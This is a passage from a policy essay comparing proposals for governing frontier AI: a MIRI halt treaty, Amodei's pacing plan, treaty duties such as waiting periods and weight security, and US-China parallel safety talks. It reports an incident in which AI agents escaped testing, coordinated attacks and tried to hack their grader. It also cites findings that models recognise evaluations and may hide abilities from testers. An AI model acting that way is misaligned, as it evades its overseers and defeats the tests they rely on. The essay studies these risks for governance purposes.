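| Amendments | The council decides | Every party must accept, or at least not reject them |

The voting rules would matter most when one country suspected another of cheating. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could veto a special inspection of its own territory, though each could still use its intelligence services to investigate the other. In the book's draft, a majority of the council could order the inspection. The book's rule would protect better against cheating by a great power, but it is easier to imagine Washington or Beijing signing MIRI's version, since neither is likely to accept an agency in which other countries could outvote it.

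The two texts also differ on how to begin. The book's drafters advise against smaller first steps because they think the situation is already out of hand, whereas the MIRI agreement includes a gradual route.

### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues describe six stages as an illustration of how events might go, not a recommendation. First, the American and Chinese leaders would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Each country would start tracking its chips. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect.

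The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 fits the second stage. But the published outcomes of their talks don't include the first stage's promise on cyberattacks, and neither government has proposed the third stage's limits.

The last two stages concern life under the halt. Countries would work on making superintelligence safe, and on related dangers such as mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power. They would then build it. MIRI's drafters do not want to give up superintelligence forever. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include:

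- an alignment research field that has successfully solved problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a single development project under global monitoring

Governments would find these conditions hard to apply. They would have to decide who counts as an expert, how much agreement makes a consensus, and what to do if the experts were satisfied but one government was not. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to raise the limits. A country that expected to be behind when the race restarted would have a reason to refuse.

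Earlier treaties offer little help in deciding when a halt should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with a rule for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. An AI treaty would need such a rule more than most because its parties would give up large economic gains.

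A fixed end date would be easy to check, but developers might spend the final years preparing to race. An expert panel could judge the danger better, though governments might not accept its judgement. Finke recommends combining the two by halting development for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. Companies would still try to satisfy the wording of any condition without making their systems safe, and opponents of AI might try to prolong the halt after the danger had passed. But governments could probably agree on Finke's version sooner, because they would not have to settle the hardest scientific questions before signing.

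### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose. The events of 2026 have changed this only a little. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. After AI systems escaped from testing in the summer, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. Most governments responded with calls for testing and information sharing, and Trump spoke against global AI rules in Shenzhen.

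MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly supplies it. That is true, and a treaty drafted in advance would then save time. But a crisis might also convince each government that it needed the most powerful AI before its rival. A more modest answer is to preserve the option of a halt. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop development, before governments decide to use it. Barnett suggests starting by tracking chips and researching how to monitor them. These measures would require giving up far less than a halt, and a government that preferred a slowdown would need many of them too.

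Progress could also make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it. They assumed that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train could fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the time to about seven months. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict.

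The drafters would respond by restricting research and lowering the limits when necessary. This approach depends heavily on a research ban that Scher himself described as hard to verify and one of the plan's weak points. Lower limits would bring smaller groups of chips under inspection, and eventually perhaps home computers. The agreement's permission to keep using existing models is also at risk. In August 2025, the drafters did not think those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. By August 2026, Barnett was warning that companies were racing to automate AI research. If an existing model could already do that work, countries would have to monitor how people used it, which would make the halt much more intrusive.

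Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also forgo useful AI abilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The economic stakes are far larger than they were for the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Scher put the market for the chemicals it restricted at about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The size of a market and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still enormous. The gap may also grow, because investors are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

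Existing models and specialised systems would preserve some of AI's benefits, but they would not replace a general model that could do a chemist's whole job. The agreement would prevent such a model because the same breadth of ability makes it dangerous. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the risk and how much a halt would reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, and expects a halt to lower it substantially, may accept decades of delay. The delay itself will probably seem a disaster to a person who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and expects advanced AI to cure major diseases.

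Civil libertarians may worry more about the power of the supervising body. It would track chips, examine training data and arrange interviews with researchers. Two governments would control it, and other countries would have little say. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so a country could acquire new duties without voting on them. It would have accepted this procedure when it joined, but many parliaments would hesitate to ratify a treaty that includes it.

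Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because control of a superintelligence could end up with one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls to prevent abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is distant or impossible, countries would be accepting a powerful surveillance system for little benefit. Wider voting rights, as in the book's draft, would make the two governments less dominant, but would also slow decisions and reduce support in Washington and Beijing.

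Another objection is that China might not comply with the treaty. Chinese regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, and local officials may protect a laboratory that brings their region investment and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The national leadership might also comply only while the country needed foreign chips, then withdraw from the treaty once it could make enough of its own.

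The MIRI agreement would address part of this problem. American inspectors would have to approve Chinese training runs in person, and people who reported violations could seek asylum abroad, so the United States would not have to rely on a Chinese regulator. International inspectors already work with Chinese agencies in the civil nuclear industry. The pollution campaign also suggests that local evasion becomes harder when China's leaders care about the result.

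However, inspection rules cannot make China's leadership care. A MIRI memo updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements since 2017 that show willingness to engage on global AI governance. These statements justify opening negotiations, but a government can want a say in the rules without wanting to stop development. China would also have doubts about the United States, because American AI companies lobby against regulation and the country left a nuclear treaty of unlimited duration in 2019, citing Russian violations.

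## The case for shared safety standards and a coordinated slowdown

Many people who share these fears want frontier development to continue under common rules. A safety-standards treaty would permit it as long as developers met agreed tests, safeguards and reporting duties. In 2026 supporters increasingly combined this idea with pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The most detailed proposals come from Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic would have to obey the rules and might profit from them.

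### Why slow down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

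A slowdown helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can examine those faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

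A coordinated slowdown has an advantage over a halt because each new model would provide evidence about how faults change as capabilities grow. But one of those models might be the first that its developers can't control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But success with present systems is limited evidence about much more capable ones, and if Amodei is wrong about those, a slower schedule would delay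 a disaster without preventing it.

### From warnings to draft rules

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, on recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI called for an international body. Amodei wrote in a policy essay the same month that Anthropic's Mythos model had proved that AI was a tool of "global and national strategic consequence".

AI lab staff made a narrower request in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman signed it. The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing down but do not call for an immediate slowdown. Shengjia Zhao, another signatory, added that pacing works only if it is international and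 that doing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps, which he wrote need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give embedded evaluators from outside the company roughly the access of an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

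*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of three rival developers backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Sam Altman made a specific promise in his reply. In the post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he committed OpenAI to independent evaluators with the same kind of access.

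Competition law would make it hard for companies to go much further by themselves, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei therefore wants government support for some forms of coordination. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

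The November essay moved from general steps to an outline of a federal law and measures that Anthropic had already taken. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of these measures. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. After training a model beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more capable successors.

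These texts contain a mixture of promises, proposed laws and hopes, which are easy to confuse:

| Author | Own commitment | Proposed law | International aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff, July | None | None | An American-backed effort to develop tools for pacing |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The same duty for other frontier companies; government support for limits on speed | Coordination with China and other authoritarian states |
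| Altman, September | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | A federal framework of safety standards | None in his reply; OpenAI had called for an international body in June |
| Musk and Hassabis, September | None in their replies | None in their replies | None in their replies |
| Amodei, November | A 14-day wait, a delayed training run and a pause in general releases | Risk assessments, tests, evaluators, a waiting period and capability thresholds | Coordination with China on safety, with export controls kept in place |

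Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The former Trump official David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he would regard the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic's motives have also drawn suspicion in China, where Fudan University published an article examining the commercial interests behind the company's proposals.

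Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). Eleven days later it announced the delay, which partly meets Sacks's challenge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that the voluntary 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. A company that waits alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage, so the gap supports his case for a common rule. It also suggests that voluntary promises provide limited safety when keeping them would hurt a company's business.

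The proposed law somewhat weakens the charge of regulatory capture. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small start-ups, though it could hinder a newcomer that was catching up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from liability just because they followed the federal rules. Large companies seeking regulation that suits them usually want the opposite on both points.

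### How much the lead over China allows

Amodei argues that if democracies slow down without China, they can give up no more time than American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they gave up more, he argues, Chinese developers would pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided. If those developers escaped the risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily.

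A simple calculation shows how the limit works. If both countries' progress can be measured on one scale, and American developers move more slowly than Chinese ones, then:

**months until China catches up = American lead in months ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed)**

Michael Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A nine-month lead would let American developers work at three quarters of Chinese speed for 36 months before China caught up. The lead would last 18 months if they worked at half speed and nine if they stopped.

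Chinese developers could shorten the lead by stealing or distilling a model, while tighter export controls on chips could lengthen it. Anthropic has called for action against both distillation and Chinese access to advanced computing power. Export controls serve Amodei's plan by giving democracies more time to slow down, but they also make it harder to get the Chinese cooperation he wants.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's most important advantage over China is its computing power, which is about nine times as great, rather than its research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the American laboratory could slow its research to its competitor's speed, which would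 take less than a third of its compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Parrack's argument is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown hands victory to China. But it depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its chips in a single national project while American companies keep theirs separate. The estimate of research speed is also uncertain, because extra chips don't help equally with every kind of experiment.

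The term "lead" is also ambiguous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities Amodei has in mind and how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. A country with the best model may have fewer drone factories than its rival, or less electricity for its data centres. The formula above is therefore less exact than it looks, because there is no single scale of progress. Governments would still have reason to worry about a rival's lead in particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, even if its general lead was small.

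A binding agreement with China could loosen Amodei's limit, because both sides could slow down without changing the gap between them. *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026) summarises his condition that compliance must be highly verifiable, or the agreement so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. This condition explains how Amodei ranks possible agreements in ABC News' account. He considers narrow bans the most feasible, such as the ban on biological weapons that he also proposed to the Security Council. Tests before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be more difficult, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

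Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares this slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison fits a speed limit better than a halt, since both countries would keep improving their systems under a limit. It is weaker on cheating, because a few months of hidden self-improvement might produce a decisive advantage, while a few hidden missiles would not have overturned the nuclear balance.

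The plan covers countries without a frontier developer in less detail. The Toda Peace Institute argues that risks on this scale need rules made by more than a coalition of democracies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting standards. That would give the rules broader legitimacy, but a small group of countries with frontier laboratories could probably agree on technical duties sooner. Negotiators could start with that group and let other countries take part in setting later standards.

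### What the treaty would contain

Amodei's legislative principles provide much of the content for a safety-standards treaty. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly maintain that constraints on frontier development and deployment can take a form that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. This gives a useful criterion for choosing among possible duties, because a duty that fails it would leave each government to judge its own conduct.

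The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on strongly enforced prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. Possible prohibitions included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

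Together, these sources suggest seven main duties:

| Duty | What each government would have to ensure | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally | EU AI Act, mainly for models that reach the European market |
| Testing | A government agency or licensed tester examines the model and can block internal training or release | The EU's power to evaluate models and restrict sales |
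| Independent evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with access to its models, training and records | Voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Incident reports | Developers report escapes and other serious failures, even when nobody was harmed | EU reporting duties; the planned US-China channel |
| Security of model weights | Developers protect a model's trained parameters against theft | The EU's requirement of adequate cybersecurity |
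| Speed limits | A new model waits before it helps to improve its successor, and capabilities do not outrun safeguards | Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait |
| Prohibitions | Nobody develops or uses AI for agreed purposes, such as making biological weapons | The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, which is political |

Several of these duties would apply before a model reached any customer, so they would cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which the EU AI Act mostly does not cover. The treaty could set minimum standards and let each country impose stricter rules, as Amodei recommends for American states.

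Independent evaluators embedded in AI companies could detect a broken promise during training, when a government would otherwise have only the company's word. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that governments require banks to admit supervisors and can impose large fines. If Anthropic invites its own evaluators, it can stop inviting them. The evaluators might also earn far less than the engineers beside them and hope for a job at the company, so Karpf expects them to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

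The existing arrangements only partly answer this criticism. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR has since published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This shows that evaluators can publish sensitive information, but investors may welcome fast progress, so it does not show that evaluators could publish findings that would badly damage the company.

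A treaty could make evaluators much less dependent on AI companies by requiring each country to guarantee evaluators' access by law. A levy on all frontier developers could pay their salaries, and a waiting period could stop them from moving straight to a company they had inspected. Companies would still know their systems better than any evaluator. But they could no longer dismiss evaluators for inconvenient reports, and making false statements to them could become an offence.

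**Testing.** Safety tests rely on models behaving the same way during the test as they would afterwards. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, and models have become far more capable since then. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well until it is over. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader.

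Tests are still useful, but a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A model that gives a tester working instructions for making a pathogen certainly has that ability, while one that gives poor instructions may lack the ability or may be hiding it. A treaty should therefore allow a failed test to stop a release without treating a passed one as proof of safety. Inspectors could also examine training records and how the model behaved when the developer's own staff used it. Amodei's evaluators would assess training processes as well as finished models. This would help, but a sufficiently careful model might deceive them during training too. Protection against theft and limits on what a model can access would still be necessary.

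Negotiators must also decide what happens when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the model's developer should pause some of its work, and that other developers should be notified and pause related work too. They could resume after putting adequate precautions in place. This would prevent rivals from gaining an advantage when a company is honest about a failure. However, a company might run weaker tests to avoid stopping the whole industry, so developers could not be left to choose the tests.

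### Turning two aims into testable duties

A treaty might say that parties "shall prevent recursive self-improvement from proceeding at an unsafe pace". Every government could sign this and none could easily prove a breach, because the text does not define an unsafe pace. A waiting period would be more precise:

> For 60 days after training ends, a developer shall not use a covered model in work intended to make any later model more capable.

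The treaty would need to define "covered model", which could mean one that scores above an agreed level on a shared set of tests, or one trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The prohibition should include unfinished versions, because a developer might use an intermediate version while training officially continues. Safety work should remain legal, but a tool that finds errors in code helps with both safety and capabilities. The treaty could therefore require developers to register safety projects in advance and keep records of every other internal use. An evaluator could then compare the records with the dates, without having to judge whether progress was too fast.

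The length of the wait would matter most if each model greatly shortened the development of the next. Suppose five successive models take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days to develop, and no work on a successor can proceed until the newest model is available to help. The table adds a wait between each model and the next:

| Waiting period | Days to complete all five models |
|---|---|
| None | 232.5 |
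| 14 days | 288.5 |
| 60 days | 472.5 |
| 90 days | 592.5 |

Without a wait, this pattern could in theory continue through any number of models within 240 days. A 60-day wait would limit it to about six new models a year, however quickly each one was built. The real delay would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic's 14 days would give staff some time to study a new model but would do little to slow a rapid sequence of them.

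Security provides a more familiar example. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and a company and an inspector could honestly disagree about what is adequate. Parrack writes that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state, so the disagreement would have practical consequences. A treaty could specify the attacker that developers must withstand, the measures they must take and a test of whether those measures work:

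> A developer shall store the weights of a covered model only at declared sites. No research site shall send out more than one megabyte of data per second in total. Each year a licensed team shall try to remove a decoy file the same size as the model.

If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to send out a one-terabyte model, compared with less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. The lower limit would give security staff time to notice the theft, and an inspector could measure the data rate. Data centres that serve millions of customers must send out far more data, so they would need different rules. The limit also would not stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive, so the annual test should include physical theft and bribery as well as hacking. The treaty would have to state what result counts as a failure,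 such as removing any usable part of the decoy before the developer raised an alarm.

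## The case for acting without a binding treaty

A parliament could require its country's developers to guard model weights or report any model's escape without any other country's agreement. Some people who would welcome such laws think governments should pass them now and leave a treaty for later. President Trump and some of his allies object to binding global rules in principle. Both groups would advise against negotiating a treaty today, but they disagree on much else, including how much governments should regulate developers.

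### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer because it believed its own security required this, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would therefore be made within the two countries, and talks between them would help each to decide well.

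Each government would make sure that domestic developers test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, and build safeguards. The two sides would then warn each other of new threats and share methods for detecting and reducing them. American researchers have more technical experience, while Chinese officials know more about regulation. Over four years, those officials have built a system of mandatory registration and testing, along with rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how that system works, but does not want the United States to copy it, since much of it conflicts with free speech.

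Exchanging test methods has a risk, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Real techniques don't come with such figures, so officials would have to guess how much each one would improve safety and capability. When a direct exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have them discuss general approaches to testing instead.

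The plan needs little trust because neither country gives anything up in return for a promise. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, the Americans can ask how Chinese laboratories test for it rather than take their word. An official who can explain which tests a model failed, and what the developer changed afterwards, has probably worked on the problem in earnest. Sheehan describes the aim as confidence in the other side's understanding, not its intentions. But a government that understands a risk may still decide to take it.

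There is some evidence that rivals can keep up this kind of contact. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the U.S. and Chinese militaries' regular talks on safety at sea that such talks survive when meetings follow a schedule, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 over Taiwan.

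The evidence that a treaty would be slow is stronger. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and may see proposals for AI limits as a covert attempt to contain it. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's admission that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. The Council of Europe's undemanding convention had one ratification after two years. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, took effect within months of passing.

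### The Brookings proposal

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, turned Sheehan's idea into an agenda, which Brookings published in July. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often to share research and plans. Neither side would make a concession in return for one from the other. They would start with a short list of risks:

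- cyberattacks that use AI
- help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- errors, such as defective code, that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure

The experts would also compare ways of testing models before release, aligning them with their users' intentions and keeping them inside secure environments. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to the best American models, any of which could turn a technical meeting into a trade negotiation. The exclusions would make the talks easier to hold, but they would also remove most of what China wants from the United States. Sheehan accepts this drawback because a government that adopts a safety measure only in return for chips is likely to carry it out half-heartedly.

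MacCarthy and Schonander cite the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons as a model, because neither country made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

They may have aimed too low. They rejected the industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which they thought was more than the next phase of talks could reasonably achieve. About ten weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel. The two leaders did not publish any red lines, so the result fell short of Triolo's proposal, but their governments were evidently ready for more than an exchange of best practices. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wanted a more ambitious agenda, and argued before the September talks that officials should discuss the loss of human control over frontier models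 despite the lack of trust.

### Which agencies would do the work

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an obstacle that goodwill would not remove. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and the officials with that power mostly can't test models. The paper calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It divides the work into five tasks, which fall to different agencies:

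| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging threats to security | National Security Agency and civilian cybersecurity offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Weighing effects on industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry and the state planning commission |
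| Conducting talks | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Giving political approval | The White House | The Communist Party's top leadership |

CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. That month, Trump also signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Security agencies can then test the model's hacking abilities in secret. Compliance is also voluntary, and the order largely leaves out other dangers, such as models that escape human control.

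China's closest equivalent to a licensing body is the Cyberspace Administration, which requires security assessments from developers of large language models but mainly regulates online content and data. The network that links China's AI safety institutes does not test models itself, though several of its members do. CAISI would therefore have no obvious counterpart in talks with China.

The Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one or two years to build a layered arrangement of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. That is a long time if Amodei is right that dangerous swarms of agents could be six to twelve months away. But a treaty would need the same testers and chain of authority, so parallel work would also help prepare for a later treaty. Nuclear, chemical and biological risks may be the easiest place to start. The US Energy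 Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties.

### State laws and the Hugging Face incident

American states have acted while Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. Cal OES says they must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU AI Act does not clearly cover internally used models unless the developer also sells them in Europe. The California law's text on Counsel Stack exempts reports to Cal OES from the state's public records law, so other governments learn of an incident only if California or the company tells them.

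New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course to earn $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The threat of bad publicity or stricter laws probably matters more than the fine.

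California's law failed the first major test of this approach, the break-in at Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear whether New York's law or a similar one in Illinois would have required a report.

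The federal order would probably not have prevented the attack either. It gives the government access to models before release, but these agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing. An exchange with China could have helped prevent the attack only if Chinese experts had known more than OpenAI about containing agents. An exchange after the attack would have been valuable, though. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, so a Chinese laboratory running similar tests would want to know how the agents had coordinated. OpenAI could explain that without revealing how to build a better model.

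The incident still supports the case for parallel steps in one respect, because its most direct remedy, better containment at an American company, needed no Chinese consent. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its test environments, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The company also asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). A state legislature can fix a faulty definition in one session, while a treaty's parties would all have to agree to the fix unless the treaty provided a faster procedure.

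National rules on developers leave a larger gap when a foreign company publishes a model's weights. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Moonshot planned to publish the weights later that month, and American regulators could not directly control this. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the United States bar cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting open models that have not passed safety tests. This would keep most businesses away from an untested model, but a determined criminal could still download it from a server abroad.

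### Whether parallel steps can restrain a race

Parallel steps work best when a measure benefits the country that adopts it, whatever its rival does. Protecting model weights against theft is one such measure, because a government that lets its best model be stolen harms itself. Testing whether a model can help someone make pathogens is another. But a country that adopts a long waiting period between models may lose its lead, so a government might accept one only if its rival did too.

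Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that week and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Legislators who promoted the state laws did not think those laws were enough, and Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York joined an Illinois colleague in calling for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

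Sheehan replies that information can slow a race even without a deal. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none, and may cut their own to keep up. Evidence of serious testing in China would weaken that excuse in Washington. This could work if both countries are being careful. But if the talks revealed that Chinese laboratories were careless, or further ahead than Americans had thought, they could speed up the race.

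Parallel steps can probably reduce accidents and theft, and sooner than a treaty could. They are much less likely to produce a slowdown that puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. Sheehan admits that the approach may prove insufficient and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus. One sign that it had failed would be a government dropping a safeguard its own testers recommended because its rival did not have it. Another would be an AI system designing its successors so quickly that a year of technical meetings would be too slow a response. But if both countries adopted strong containment and testing rules and kept to them during the next trade dispute, supporters of a treaty would have to explain what a binding text would add.

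### Trump's and Sacks's case against global rules

Trump bluntly stated the opposing view at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control and stifle SI", meaning AI in general (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He did not want to destroy its "tremendous potential", he said (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*).

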